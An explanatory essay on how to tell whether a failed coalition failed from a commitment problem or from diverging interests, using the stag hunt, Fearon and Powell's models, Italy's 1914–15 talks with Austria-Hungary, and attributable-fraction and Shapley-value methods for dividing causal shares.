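Both like the top left cell best. If Anna is sure that Ben will hunt the stag, she will hunt it too, because 9 is more than 8. But if she thinks he will hunt a hare with probability *q*, her expected payoff is 9(1 − *q*) from hunting the stag and 8(1 − *q*) + 7*q* from hunting a hare. She hunts the stag only if *q* is at most one eighth, so a modest doubt is enough to make both hunt hares, even though both would rather share the stag.

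The stag hunt resembles a commitment problem, since a contract that fined anyone who chased a hare would bring the hunters back together, but it fails the second condition for being one. Each hunter does best by keeping the deal if the other does, so neither is tempted to break it. They lack assurance about each other's choice. The stag hunt is therefore not a counterexample to the claim about commitment problems.

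Aumann argued that it might not help for Anna to tell Ben she will hunt the stag. Even if she secretly plans to hunt a hare, she wants Ben to go after the stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would make the same promise whatever she intended, so Ben learns nothing from it. But if Anna expects Ben to believe her, hunting the stag becomes her own best choice, so she would want to keep her promise. Although Ben has no proof of her plan, Aumann's argument therefore doesn't show that he would be foolish to trust her.

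Aumann's objection also depends on the partners' interests diverging. If Anna hunts a hare, she gains 1 when Ben goes after the stag instead of a hare, and he loses 7. If she gave his payoff a weight *w* of more than one seventh, she would prefer to warn him, because 7 + 7*w* would be more than 8. Her promise to hunt the stag would then give him information again, since she wouldn't make it while planning to hunt a hare.

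Alignment makes talk more useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the hunters will coordinate. If each has a weight of 1, they both value hunting stag together at 18, hunting hare together at 14 and a mismatch at 8, so they rank every outcome identically. But if they cannot talk, Anna will hunt a hare when she thinks Ben is more than 62.5 per cent likely to do so. Some writers may want to define a commitment problem as any failure that a binding promise would have prevented. The claim fails on that looser definition, because these hunters can miss the stag even though their aims are the same. An agreed plan would be enough to help them, as it would the two friends waiting at different stations.

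### Fear of a betrayal that nobody intends

The fully aligned hunters know each other's aims. Partners who share an aim without knowing it can fail for a different reason. In the small example from the previous section, partners get 3 each alone and 5 each together, and a betrayed partner gets 0. Suppose that both in fact want the same thing, but the first partner thinks there is a probability *q* that the second wants something else and will betray the coalition. The first partner joins only if

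5(1 − *q*) ≥ 3,

which means that *q* can be at most 0.4. If the first partner's fear is stronger than that, the coalition never forms. The second partner would have kept its word, and neither gets the 5 that both wanted. (The alignment weight of 0.4 that saved the coalition earlier measured what the second partner cared about, and it equals this threshold only because of the numbers chosen.)

The threshold applies only if a traitor would use its 7 for something the first partner does not want. If the first partner valued the other's payoff as highly as its own, however the other used it, the first partner would join even if certain of betrayal, because 0 + 7 is more than the 3 + 3 they would get by working apart. People who fear a traitor usually think the traitor's gains will serve the wrong cause, so believing that the other side has different aims can keep people apart who would otherwise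 make sacrifices for each other.

Even mild fear of betrayal can stop a larger group from forming. If a single traitor would leave loyal members with 0 instead of 5, and each member thinks every other has an independent 90 per cent chance of being loyal, a group of five can form, because each member expects 5 × 0.9⁴, or about 3.28. In a group of six, the figure falls to about 2.95, and everyone prefers to work alone, even though all six may be loyal.

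The second partner already shares the aim fully, so more goodwill from it would make no difference. Evidence of that goodwill would help, as would an expected penalty of more than 2, which would deter a selfish partner without affecting a loyal one. With that penalty in place, the first partner would be willing to join without knowing which kind of partner it had.

Doubt about motives can also help people cooperate. Chari describes a result by David Kreps and colleagues that applies when the capital-tax model runs for a long but limited time. If consumers are certain of the government's motives, its promises unravel from the last period backwards. But suppose they see even a tiny chance that the government will keep taxes low in the last period, though its own reasoning favours raising them. Every government then has a reason to build a reputation for keeping taxes low, and consumers may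 store their goods most of the time. Doubt helps here because consumers would otherwise expect the government to break its promises. Between loyal partners, who would otherwise expect good faith, a large enough chance of bad faith can ruin a deal.

The failure of two loyal partners is not a commitment problem on Fearon's definition, because neither has an incentive to renege. It looks more like his other cause of failure, private information, since the second partner knows its own motives and cannot prove them. But the first partner would have treated a real traitor exactly the same way, and a binding promise would have saved the deal in either case. If the definition required a real temptation to renege, classifying Ruth's departure from the warehouse would depend on Sam's private intention, which neither the neighbour nor the accountant could observe.

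The definition of a commitment problem is more useful if it includes a deal that fails because one party thinks it likely enough that another would gain by breaking it. The original claim that a commitment problem requires an actual divergence of interests is then false. But the fear must still be about what the other party wants. If one partner worried only that the other was clumsy, a penalty would not make the other more skilful, and a sincere promise to try would not reassure anyone. A commitment problem therefore requires either an actual or a feared divergence of interests.

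## Classifying a failure by what would have prevented it

The members of a failed coalition almost always wanted different things, so an analyst learns more by asking what would have kept them together. The table orders the possible answers so that the analyst can rule out the simplest explanations first.

| Test | Evidence needed | What the answer means |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the parties stand to gain more in total together than apart? | What each expected to get inside and outside the coalition when it made its choice | If not, parting was efficient and nothing failed |
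| 2. Could some feasible division have left every party better off than its outside option? | The least each party would have taken, and what the parties were able to hand over | If not, deadlock |
| 3. Would each party have kept the deal without a penalty? | What each could gain from a breach when its turn came, and what its partners expected it to do | If not, and nothing supplied a penalty, a possible commitment problem |
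| 4. Did hidden information, a quarrel over shares or miscoordination stop the deal? | Private papers compared with what each side told the other, the sequence of offers, any agreed plan | If so, a failure of information, bargaining or coordination |
| 5. Did anyone's interests change after signing? | Dated statements of aims from before and after | If so, and nobody could have foreseen it, a change of interests |

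An analyst applying these tests to the warehouse would agree with the accountant. Both builders would have gained by finishing, but Sam had a reason to reopen the split and faced no penalty for it. Ruth may not have known what he intended, but a binding contract would have made his intentions unimportant. They had already agreed on their shares, and Sam had believed from the start that he deserved more than half, so neither haggling nor a change in his views explains why she left.

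The analyst has to ask whether the coalition would have gone ahead if every promise had been binding, as well as whether anyone had a reason to cheat. Most deals tempt someone to cheat, and the parties may have disagreed over something else first. For example, if Ruth and Sam had each held out for 60 of the expected profit of 100, there would have been no deal for a court to enforce.

Changes of interest are also hard to classify. Suppose Sam was content with half when he shook hands, and wanted more only after the price of kitchens doubled. If Ruth could have foreseen this, she had reason to doubt him from the beginning, and the case is a commitment problem. If nobody could have foreseen it, the agreement was sound when they made it, and his new interests ended the partnership. Even then, a contract signed for some other reason would have held Sam to half, so an analyst could still blame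 the lack of one.

The first two tests usually agree, because partners who can make more together can usually divide the gain in money. The tests can disagree when the gain can be divided only in certain ways. Suppose the finished building will contain only two flats, worth 45 and 25, and neither builder has cash to compensate the other. Together they would make 70, compared with 60 apart, but whoever took the smaller flat would have done better alone, so they seem to be deadlocked.

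### Why the categories move

Ruth and Sam could toss a coin for the larger flat. Before the toss, each would expect 35 on average, which is more than the 30 that other work pays, so the deal is worthwhile for both. But if they toss at the start, the loser will leave, because the smaller flat is worth only 25. If they toss when the building is finished, Sam could lose and keep the larger flat anyway, since the building is in his name. The deadlock has become a commitment problem, because they need a way to hold the loser to the result.

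Powell made this argument about territory that two states cannot divide. Suppose one state would win a war over it with probability *p*, and fighting would destroy a fraction *d* of its value. The states then expect *p*(1 − *d*) and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) from war, and *p* and 1 − *p* from a lottery with the same odds. If *p* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.2, war is worth 0.48 and 0.32, while the lottery is worth 0.6 and 0.4. Both states prefer the lottery, but the loser would get nothing from it and could still go to war. Powell compared this to a contract dispute in which arbitration would save both parties money, but only if the loser could not go to court afterwards.

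Fearon accepted indivisible goods as a separate explanation for war in principle, but doubted that they mattered much in practice. Powell removed them from the list, leaving hidden information and commitment. His reclassification works only if the parties could use a lottery. If two governments would lose power for tossing a coin over a holy city, the lottery is not a feasible deal and the case is a deadlock again. A lottery also cannot help with the 60,000-pound warehouse, because the builders would get 30,000 each on average with or without a coalition.

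The boundary between a commitment problem and a quarrel over shares can also move. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modelled two states that must first choose between two deals, each favouring one of them. Each state holds out in the hope that the other will give in, though both are worse off for every year without a deal. Once one gives in, they start to cooperate. Either can then gain by cheating until the other notices, after which neither cooperates again.

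Let *r* be the rate at which the states discount the future, so that a low *r* means they care a lot about later years. A deal holds only if *r* multiplied by the time that cheating goes unnoticed stays below a limit set by the payoffs. If *r* falls to a tenth, the deal can survive cheating that goes unnoticed for ten times as long. This is why people usually think a long future helps cooperation.

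A long future also makes the states bargain harder. If neither gives in at once, the average time until they agree is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]).

Here *x* and *y* are what the first state gets each year from its better and worse deal, and the second state gets 1 minus that amount. *c*₁ and *c*₂ are what the two states lose each year without a deal. In one of Fearon's examples, *x* is 1, *y* is 0, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are both 5, and *r* is 10 per cent a year, so the average wait is one year. If *r* were 1 per cent, the average wait would be ten years. The state that holds out longest gets the better terms for many years, and a year's delay is a small loss by comparison.

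The result depends partly on limiting the states to two deals. Fearon noted that in standard models, bargainers who can propose any compromise and know each other's payoffs typically agree at once. When they are unsure of each other's payoffs, theory makes no single prediction. He also found that a lopsided deal between equally powerful states is harder to enforce than an even one, because the side with the worse terms is more tempted to cheat. If such a deal collapsed, an analyst could blame weak enforcement or the unfair split, and might be able to show that fixing either would have saved it.

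These links affect which failures an analyst can observe. States that expect cheating have little reason to negotiate seriously, so the negotiations on record tend to be those in which enforcement looked manageable. Fearon cites Putnam and Bayne, who found little sign that fear of cheating had hampered the 1978 Bonn economic summit. One would expect this if the worst commitment problems never got as far as a summit. A study that looks only at serious negotiations will probably undercount commitment problems.

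Fearon's article gives another reason to be wary of Oye's advice about deadlock. In the studies of missed cooperation that he reviewed, both sides usually lost something by failing to reach a deal, which suggests that a worthwhile deal existed and that they were holding out for better terms. Some scholars argue that states turn down profitable deals because a rival would gain more from them. Fearon reclassified this as a commitment problem, because the rival cannot promise not to use its extra strength later. To apply that label, he wanted evidence that leaders feared the deal would lead to military danger or extortion. In the trade disputes that scholars cited, he found mainly hard bargaining over economic advantage.

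Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, offers a longer list. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that can do most of what people can, but the list applies to any agents that maximise what they expect to gain. It covers costly conflict, meaning conflict that leaves all the agents worse off than some other outcome would have. The main causes are:

- private information that the agents cannot or will not disclose;
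- an inability to commit to a peaceful settlement;
- miscoordination, as when each side binds itself in advance to demands that turn out to be incompatible.

An appendix adds some less likely causes. The agents may be fighting over something they can neither divide nor allocate by lottery. They may settle into a bad pattern although a better one is available, like two hunters who each chase hares when they could catch a stag together. An agent may also refuse to cooperate because it fears that others will punish it for cooperating. Clifton thinks the list is complete apart from a few implausible cases, but the argument for this is informal. Powell was less willing to count coordination failure as a cause, because he thought it explained little without a theory of why the parties would settle on the worse pattern.

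Clifton includes conflicting interests through what Clifton calls conflict-prone preferences, such as spite or a taste for risk, rather than listing them as a separate main cause. These preferences narrow the range of deals that the agents prefer to fighting. In Fearon's example, two people have $100 to divide, and each expects $30 from a fight. Suppose that each has an alignment weight of −0.5, so every dollar the other gets feels like a loss of 50 cents. Each then needs at least $43.33, and the range of acceptable splits shrinks from $40 wide to about $13. At a weight of −1, only an equal split avoids a fight, and at weights below −1, no split does.

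Suppose someone asks his partner for $60. An indifferent partner would give it to him, but a spiteful one would fight. If he does not know that his partner is spiteful, both his ignorance and his partner's spite cause the fight. He would have asked for less if he had known, and there would have been no fight if his partner had been indifferent.

### Italy and Austria-Hungary, 1914–15

When the First World War began, Italy belonged to the Triple Alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary. It stayed neutral when Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, and in December 1914 it asked Austria-Hungary for compensation under Article VII of their treaty, which required an agreement and compensation before either country occupied territory in the Balkans, even temporarily. They discussed a deal in which Austria-Hungary would give up some of its own land, while Italy would stay neutral and let Austria-Hungary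 act freely in the Balkans. The talks failed, and in May 1915 Italy ended the alliance and went to war with Austria-Hungary.

Much of the correspondence appears in the Royal Italian Embassy in London's *Diplomatic Documents Submitted to the Italian Parliament* (1915). On 9 March Baron Burián, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, accepted that his country would have to cede land. By 2 April he had offered the districts of Trent, Rovereto, Riva and Borgo and most of Tione, roughly the Trentino. On 8 April Sidney Sonnino, the Italian foreign minister, asked for a larger part of Tyrol, the towns of Gorizia and Gradisca near Italy's eastern border, and a group of islands off Dalmatia. He also wanted Trieste, Austria's main port, to become an independent state. On 16 April Burián enlarged his offer in Tyrol but refused Sonnino's other demands.

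They also disagreed about timing. Sonnino wanted Italy to occupy the land as soon as both sides signed, but Burián would hand it over only after the war ended. According to Rauchensteiner's *The First World War* (2014), Vienna had planned to wait until then from the start.

An analyst can code this as a case of conflicting claims. Italy had an outside option besides staying neutral without compensation, because it was also negotiating with Britain, France and Russia, the Entente powers. Rauchensteiner records that Italy asked them for the Trentino, South Tyrol, Trieste, Gorizia, Istria and a long stretch of Dalmatia. He judges that the Entente conceded more than Austria-Hungary could have offered even in the best case. If so, no division acceptable to Vienna could match what Italy could get from the Entente, and the talks were deadlocked.

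Several telegrams support this reading. On 31 March Sonnino wrote that, even leaving timing aside, the offer did too little for Italy's national aspirations and military position and was inadequate compensation for a free hand in the Balkans. On 29 April Burián replied that some of Italy's demands affected Austria-Hungary's vital interests. When Sonnino ended the alliance on 3 May, he complained first that the land on offer was insufficient and only then that it would come late.

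The deadlock is less certain than it looks. Italy could take the Entente's offer only by going to war, and its politicians disagreed about whether that was worthwhile. According to *Austria's Bid for Italian Neutrality*, a newspaper report from May 1915, the former prime minister Giolitti favoured accepting Austria's concessions. Rauchensteiner writes that Germany also offered to return parts of Silesia to Austria if Vienna gave in to Italy, and large enough compensation from an outsider can make a deal possible. In favour of a deadlock, *A Difficult Decision. The London Treaty and Italian Foreign Policy 1914–1915* stresses Italy's economic dependence on Britain and its exposure to British and French forces in the Mediterranean, dangers that no amount of land in Tyrol would have removed.

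We can also attribute the same failure to a promise that Italy could not believe. On 20 March Sonnino told the Austro-Hungarian ambassador in Rome that by the end of the war Italy would have done everything it had promised by staying neutral. Austria-Hungary would only have made a promise that its parliaments might reject. Italy would then have been in the position that Ruth feared once the roof was on.

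Three days later Sonnino explained when he expected the promise to fail. He was inclined to believe that a victorious Austria would keep its word. But if Austria lost, it would have to give up provinces to its enemies, and he thought its people would refuse to hand over more to a country that had not fought. Germany had offered to guarantee the transfer, but if both countries lost, the guarantee would be weaker just when Austria was most tempted to break its promise.

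Burián answered that a signed treaty was more than a promise and that the parliaments were sure to approve it. On 29 April he proposed that a joint commission start work on the transfer as soon as both sides had signed. This did not satisfy Italy. Sonnino had already described the dispute over timing as apparently insurmountable, and his ambassador in Vienna expected it to persist even if Burián conceded all the territory. Rauchensteiner thinks Italy had good reason for distrust, because Austria-Hungary might have retaken the land at the first opportunity. Yet he also reports that Vienna had firmly ruled out a later war of revenge. If Vienna was sincere, Italy feared a betrayal that Vienna did not intend at the time.

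Handing over the land at once would have created a similar problem for Austria-Hungary. Most of its army was fighting elsewhere, as Burián pointed out, so it would have had to rely on Italy to stay neutral after Italian troops moved in. Sonnino told the German ambassador that unless Italy got the land immediately, no Italian government could guarantee to restrain the public's enthusiasm for war. He also argued that Italians would not tolerate soldiers from the ceded districts having to go on dying for a country that was no longer theirs.

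The disputes over land and timing affected each other. In a telegram of 22 March in the Royal Italian Embassy in London collection, Sonnino warned that immediate transfer would strengthen the case for moderate demands in Italy, while every delay would encourage larger ones. If Italy thought it had only an even chance of receiving a promised district, it would need a promise of twice as much land to be as well off as with a certain transfer. Part of the apparent conflict over territory may therefore have been a response to doubt that the promise would be kept.

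Taken at face value, the telegrams suggest that neither a binding promise nor a larger offer would have been enough for Italy by itself, because Sonnino considered the offer too small and did not trust the promise behind it. The coder has to record both causes or choose one, and that choice will affect any percentage later calculated from the cases.

### How coders go wrong

The easiest mistake is to infer a party's interests from the breach. It is circular to claim that Italy left the alliance because it wanted Austrian land more than it wanted an ally, and then cite its departure as proof. A party can leave a coalition it wanted to succeed, as Ruth did when she would have preferred to finish the building. A coder needs evidence from before the breach of what the party wanted, and should check whether a party that wanted the deal but feared betrayal would have behaved the same way.

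Coders can also mistake a member's later interests for those it had when it signed. Sonnino's demands of April 1915 do not show what Italy wanted when it joined the alliance, or even what he would have accepted in December 1914, when he asked for compensation in his first telegram without naming any territory. By his own account, the alliance began as a defensive one, and Italy and Austria-Hungary added the Balkan terms when they renewed it in new circumstances. Austria-Hungary's promise to hand over land after the war also looks worthless now because the empire lost and broke up in 1918, but nobody could be sure in March 1915 that this would happen.

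A third error is to treat stated reasons as motives. The Italian government selected the telegrams and laid them before parliament on 20 May 1915, days before it declared war. It had good reason to choose ones that showed it negotiating in good faith. But on 16 March the prime minister, Antonio Salandra, had written privately to Sonnino that Vienna should be allowed to believe in a friendly solution, "all the more so, the less we believe in it," as Rauchensteiner quotes him. Salandra had also told the king that the army was not ready to enter the war immediately, so Italy had a reason to keep negotiating.

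The letter makes conflicting claims the more likely explanation, at least from the middle of March. Sonnino may have insisted on immediate transfer partly because he expected Vienna to refuse. But he had raised the demand before Salandra wrote the letter, and his reason for it could have been sincere even if it was also convenient. According to Rauchensteiner, Italy also worried about promises when it dealt with the Entente, which suggests the concern was real. It asked the Entente to promise not to make a separate peace, and wanted military and naval agreements that would keep its new allies fighting alongside it.

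Yet Italy accepted a delay from the Entente that it would not accept from Vienna. The land it was promised in London would also come only after a war. Italy's own army would fight for that land, which may have made the delay easier to accept. The Entente would also give away Austria's territory instead of its own, so it probably had less to gain by breaking its promise.

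## Computing a share, and why it has no single value

Suppose an analyst has applied these tests to 100 failed coalitions and knows exactly what would have saved each one, which nobody knows for Italy in 1915. Each coalition had two members, who stood to gain more in total together than apart.

In 60 cases the coalition failed because of a commitment problem, as in the warehouse example. Full enforcement, meaning a penalty larger than any temptation, would have saved these coalitions, and so would a fully shared aim, if both members knew they shared it.

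In the other 40 cases, no feasible division suited both members. They were like two builders with flats worth 45 and 25 who had no cash to even things out and were unwilling to toss a coin. A penalty for breaking a deal would not have helped them, because they had no deal to break. They would have benefited from a shared aim, since builders who cared only about the total would prefer 70 to 60 and would not mind who got which flat.

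| What changes | Failures prevented | Failures that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Full enforcement only | 60 | 40 |
| Fully shared aim only | 100 | 0 |
| Both | 100 | 0 |

An attributable share is the fraction of failures that would not have happened if one named cause had been absent. Weak enforcement therefore has a share of 60 per cent and diverging interests a share of 100 per cent. The shares add up to 160 per cent because 60 coalitions count towards both.

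To make the shares add up to 100, the analyst has to decide how to divide those 60 between the causes. One method is to remove the causes one at a time and credit each with the additional failures its removal prevents. If the analyst removes the enforcement problem first, enforcement is credited with 60 and diverging interests with the remaining 40, which is roughly how Ruth's accountant would count. If the analyst removes diverging interests first, they are credited with all 100 and enforcement with none, as the neighbour might prefer.

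Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, use the same method. Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, define such a share as the number of cases left after removing some causes, minus the number left after removing one more, divided by the original number. They point out that the shares add up to the same total whatever order the causes are removed in, though the order affects the size of each share. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* gives an example in which smoking accounted for 41.2 per cent of chronic cough, and smoking and dust at work together accounted for 51.2 per cent. If smoking is removed first, dust's share is only 10.0 per cent, even if removing dust alone would have prevented more than that.

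### Averaging the two orders

An analyst with no reason to prefer either order can average them. Enforcement then gets (60 + 0)/2 = 30, and diverging interests get (40 + 100)/2 = 70. This average is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a coalition's gains among its members.

It is more than a way of splitting the difference, because it is the only rule that meets all of these conditions:

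- The shares add up to what removing all the causes together would achieve.
- A cause gets nothing if removing it never makes a difference.
- Two causes get equal shares if removing either always has the same effect.
- The shares for two separate groups of cases add up to the shares for the groups combined.

Because of the last condition, the analyst can treat the 60 and the 40 separately. In the 60, either change would have been enough, so each cause gets 30. In the 40, enforcement would have made no difference, so diverging interests get all 40. The totals are again 30 and 70.

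The equal split of the 60 is a choice about fairness. Nothing about the warehouse shows that Sam's wish for a bigger share and the missing contract each caused exactly half of the break-up. An analyst could instead scale down the separate shares, 60 and 100, until they add up to 100, which would give 37.5 and 62.5.

The Shapley value also depends on how the analyst lists the causes. Suppose that in each of the 60 cases either a court or a reputation worth protecting would have held the tempted member to the deal. If the analyst lists "no court" and "no reputation" separately, removing any one of three causes would have saved the coalition, so each gets 20. Weak enforcement now gets 40 in total instead of 30, and diverging interests fall from 70 to 60, although the coalitions have not changed. *Approaches to quantify the contribution of multiple anemia risk factors* recommends averaging to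 resolve the arbitrary choice of order, which it does, but the result can still change with an arbitrary choice of how to list the causes.

Each calculation answers a different question.

| Calculation | Weak enforcement | Diverging interests | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cause removed alone | 60 | 100 | How many failures would each change prevent if the other cause stayed? |
| Enforcement fixed first | 60 | 40 | Once every deal is binding, how many more failures would a shared aim prevent? |
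| Interests fixed first | 0 | 100 | Once everyone shares an aim, how many more failures would enforcement prevent? |
| Average of both orders | 30 | 70 | How would a bill for the failures divide if the causes shared the overlap equally? |
| Separate shares scaled down to total 100 | 37.5 | 62.5 | How would it divide in proportion to the number of failures each change alone would prevent? |
| Failures only this change prevents | 0 | 40 | How many failures would this change prevent that the other would not? |

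None of these is the true share. Every row is consistent with what would have happened to all 100 coalitions under each change. The analyst already knows those outcomes, so more research into the cases would not show which row to use.

The ranking of the two causes also changes between rows, since enforcement has the larger share in one of them. In *Causation comes in degrees*, Demirtas (2022) defends the everyday idea that one thing can be more of a cause than another. If that is right, diverging interests might be the bigger cause here, because they were present in every failure. But a ranking would not by itself determine how many of the 60 failures to assign to each cause.

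People sometimes have to divide a total anyway, as when a court must decide how much each of several wrongdoers should pay for an injury they all contributed to. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* argues that game theory can make such decisions clearer and more consistent. This is a good use for the Shapley value, because the court needs a fair way to divide the damages. But someone deciding whether to spend money on better contracts needs to know how many coalitions the contracts would save, and that number is not 30.

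### Why the overlap does not go away

The overlap would matter less if it came only from the invented numbers. If only enforcement would have saved 60 coalitions and only a shared aim would have saved the other 40, both orders, the average and the separate removals would all give 60 and 40.

But the first 60 could not exist. Partners who want exactly the same thing have no temptation to break a deal, as the proof about shared rankings showed. So a fully shared aim would also prevent any failure that a penalty would have prevented, except when partners miscoordinate or disagree about the facts.

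More generally, if full enforcement would prevent *e* per cent of the failures in which the members had a joint gain to lose, the separate shares add up to 100 + *e*, because a shared aim would prevent all of those failures. The Shapley value for enforcement is *e*/2, so an analyst using it with these two causes would attribute only half the failures to weak enforcement even if binding contracts would have prevented all of them.

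The biologist Richard Lewontin explained the general problem in a 1974 article about genes and environment, *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006). His example is two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks fairly measures his contribution. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin argued that when causes interact to produce a single event, nobody can assign a quantity to each.

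Lewontin distinguished this problem from that of telling alternative causes apart, which he thought worth doing where possible. By that distinction, the analyst can truthfully report that 60 of the 100 coalition failures were commitment problems and 40 were deadlocks, since each case is one or the other. But it would be a mistake to conclude that conflicting interests did not cause the 60, because those failures required both a temptation and the lack of a penalty, just as the wall required both bricks and mortar.

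In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober contrasted cases like these with Newtonian physics, where it makes sense to ask how much each of two forces contributed to an object's acceleration. Each force would produce a certain acceleration on its own, and the two add together. No comparable law determines how much failure a missing contract would produce if the partners had no conflict.

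In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed a model that shows where percentages above 100 come from. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland 2005) explains it with a light switch. Flipping the switch seems to cause the light to come on, but the light also needs power, sound wiring and a working bulb. Rothman and Greenland call a complete set of conditions that inevitably produces an effect a sufficient cause, and each condition in it a component cause. Removing any one component stops that set from producing the effect.

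The 100 coalitions failed through two such sets. In 60 of them, diverging interests combined with weak enforcement, and in the other 40 they combined with a gain that the members could not divide acceptably. Diverging interests belong to both sets, so their attributable share is 100 per cent. Weak enforcement belongs only to the first set, so its share is 60 per cent.

Rothman and Greenland give a similar example, using invented rates of head and neck cancer. Each year, the disease affects 12 in every 100,000 people who both smoke and drink. The rate would be 3 if they drank but didn't smoke, and 4 if they smoked but didn't drink. Smoking therefore accounts for 9 of the 12 cases, or 75 per cent, and drinking for 8, or 67 per cent. These shares add up to 142 per cent. With more causes, the sum could be higher, and Rothman and Greenland note that it has "no upper limit."

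A large share for one cause therefore does not limit the shares of the others. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40 per cent of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Some critics added up the shares for causes such as smoking, diet and alcohol, and replied that much less than 40 per cent was left. Rothman and Greenland reject this reply because one case can have several causes, though the original estimate might still have been too high. Similarly, evidence that conflicting interests contributed to 90 per cent of failed alliances would not mean that weak enforcement contributed to at most 10 per cent.

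A share of 100 per cent also does not mean that only one remedy will work. A suitable diet can prevent the intellectual disability that phenylketonuria may cause, Rothman and Greenland write, even though many people think of the disease as purely genetic. Diverging interests were present in all 100 failures, but binding contracts would have prevented 60 of them without changing what anyone wanted.

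### The match and the oxygen

People who blame weak enforcement have a good reply. A fire needs both oxygen and a match, but an investigator blames the match because oxygen was also present in all the buildings that did not burn. Similarly, if the members of nearly all coalitions want different things, a historian who wants to know why some coalitions failed and others lasted should look at enforcement rather than at conflicting interests.

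Scientists and lawyers often reason this way. Waters observes in *Causes that Make a Difference* (2007) that geneticists usually treat genes as causes and the rest of the cell as background, although both are necessary. According to Lipton's *Causation Outside the Law* (1992), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argue in *Causation in the Law* that courts rely on ordinary causal judgments to decide which of the factors necessary for a harm count as its causes.

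The reply works when the divergence is the same in the coalitions being compared. In Powell's model of a rising and a declining state, for example, both sides always want the whole prize, so the speed of the shift in power explains which pairs fight. If 100 partnerships have the same temptations and lack of concern for each other, and only those without contracts fail, enforcement explains the difference completely.

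But whether something counts as background depends on the comparison. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with yellow shanks, a trait that appears in certain strains of fowl when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, and concludes that the trait comes from diet. Each farmer has noticed a real difference between his birds, but the trait needs both the genes and the corn.

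Someone who studies alliances between states may be in the first farmer's position. No world court can reliably force states to keep their promises, so enforcement is often weak in all the alliances being compared. Differences in what states want may then explain much of why some alliances last and others break up. A lawyer who studies business partners with similar aims, only some of whom have contracts, would instead find that the contracts explain much of the difference. The argument about the match can therefore support the neighbour as easily as the accountant.

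It can also mislead when both causes vary. Suppose that coalitions with diverging interests always fail without a contract and fail 40 per cent of the time with one, while coalitions with a shared aim never fail. Suppose also that wary strangers sign contracts, while close relatives rely on a handshake. Of 100 partnerships with contracts, all have diverging interests and 40 fail. Of 100 with handshakes, 60 have a shared aim and survive, and the other 40 have diverging interests and fail. Contracts look useless because the failure rate is 40 per cent in both groups, but among partners with diverging interests they cut the rate from 100 per cent to 40 per cent.

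Before treating divergence as background, an analyst should therefore compare the coalitions that failed with those that survived. Evidence from before the outcome should show whether members faced similar temptations, whether a breach would have done similar harm to their partners, and whether they cared about each other to a similar degree. If the two groups differ in these respects, comparing only coalitions that are alike in them may still isolate the effect of enforcement.

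Divergence is still a cause even when it is constant. In *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, Northcott (2009) agrees with Waters that researchers may sometimes be justified in focusing on genes, but denies that this defeats the traditional argument that genes and other necessary factors are on a par as causes. For coalitions, the match argument justifies saying that enforcement explains why one partnership outlasted another, but it does not show that weak enforcement caused, say, 80 per cent of a partnership's failure.

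### Which question has an answer

It is reasonable to ask how many of these failures enforcement would have prevented, though the question can be hard to answer. It must specify a population and a level of enforcement. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* (Ferguson and O’Connell, 2024) gives the medical version. Saying that smoking accounts for 12 per cent of heart failure in Ireland means that 12 per cent of the cases would not occur in an otherwise similar Ireland where nobody smoked.

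The level of the penalty matters because temptations differ. Suppose that, of the 60 commitment problems, 20 involved a temptation of 10, 25 a temptation of 20, and 15 a temptation of 50, and that nobody cared about their partner. A penalty of 10 would save 20 coalitions, a penalty of 20 would save 45, and a penalty of 50 would save all 60. "Better enforcement" could refer to any of these penalties.

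Small improvements can also interact differently from large ones. In the earlier example with a temptation of 2 and a harm of 5, either a penalty of 2 or an alignment weight of 0.4 is enough to save the coalition. If 60 failed coalitions all had these payoffs, each change alone would prevent every failure, and the shares would add up to 200 per cent. If both changes were half as large, neither a penalty of 1 nor a weight of 0.2 would save any of the coalitions alone, so the shares would add up to zero, even though the two together would save all 60.

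The analyst also has to say what the members could have agreed to. Suppose that in 25 of the 40 deadlocks the members would have tossed a coin for the larger share if they could have held the loser to the result. Full enforcement would then have prevented 85 failures instead of 60. The Shapley value for weak enforcement would rise from 30 to 42.5, only because the analyst had counted a coin toss as a possible deal.

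The imagined change may also have other effects. Ferguson and colleagues warn that removing one risk factor can alter another, as when a better diet lowers blood pressure. Partners who know that a court will hold them to a deal may bargain harder over its terms, as Fearon's model of long-lasting agreements suggests. If full enforcement would prevent 60 of the original failures but cause 10 successful coalitions to collapse in haggling, it would reduce the total number of failures by only 50.

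The choice of which break-ups to count matters just as much. If the analyst adds 50 break-ups in which the members did better in total apart than together, enforcement would have prevented 60 of 150, or 40 per cent, and a shared aim would have prevented 100 of 150, or about 67 per cent.

An analyst who settles all of this can estimate how many failures enforcement would have prevented. Asking what percentage of failures was due to commitment rather than interests, however, presupposes that each failure had only one cause, and the 60 had both. That question has an answer only if the person asking it also chooses a convention for dividing the 60, such as the order of removal or an equal split.

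### A rule for reporting shares

Anyone who reports such a percentage should therefore state three things:

- **The counterfactual:** what would have been different, by how much, and what would have stayed the same.
- **The population:** which coalitions the analyst counted, including whether the count covers deals that never got as far as serious talks.
- **The overlap:** how many failures either change alone would have prevented, and how many only the two together would have prevented.

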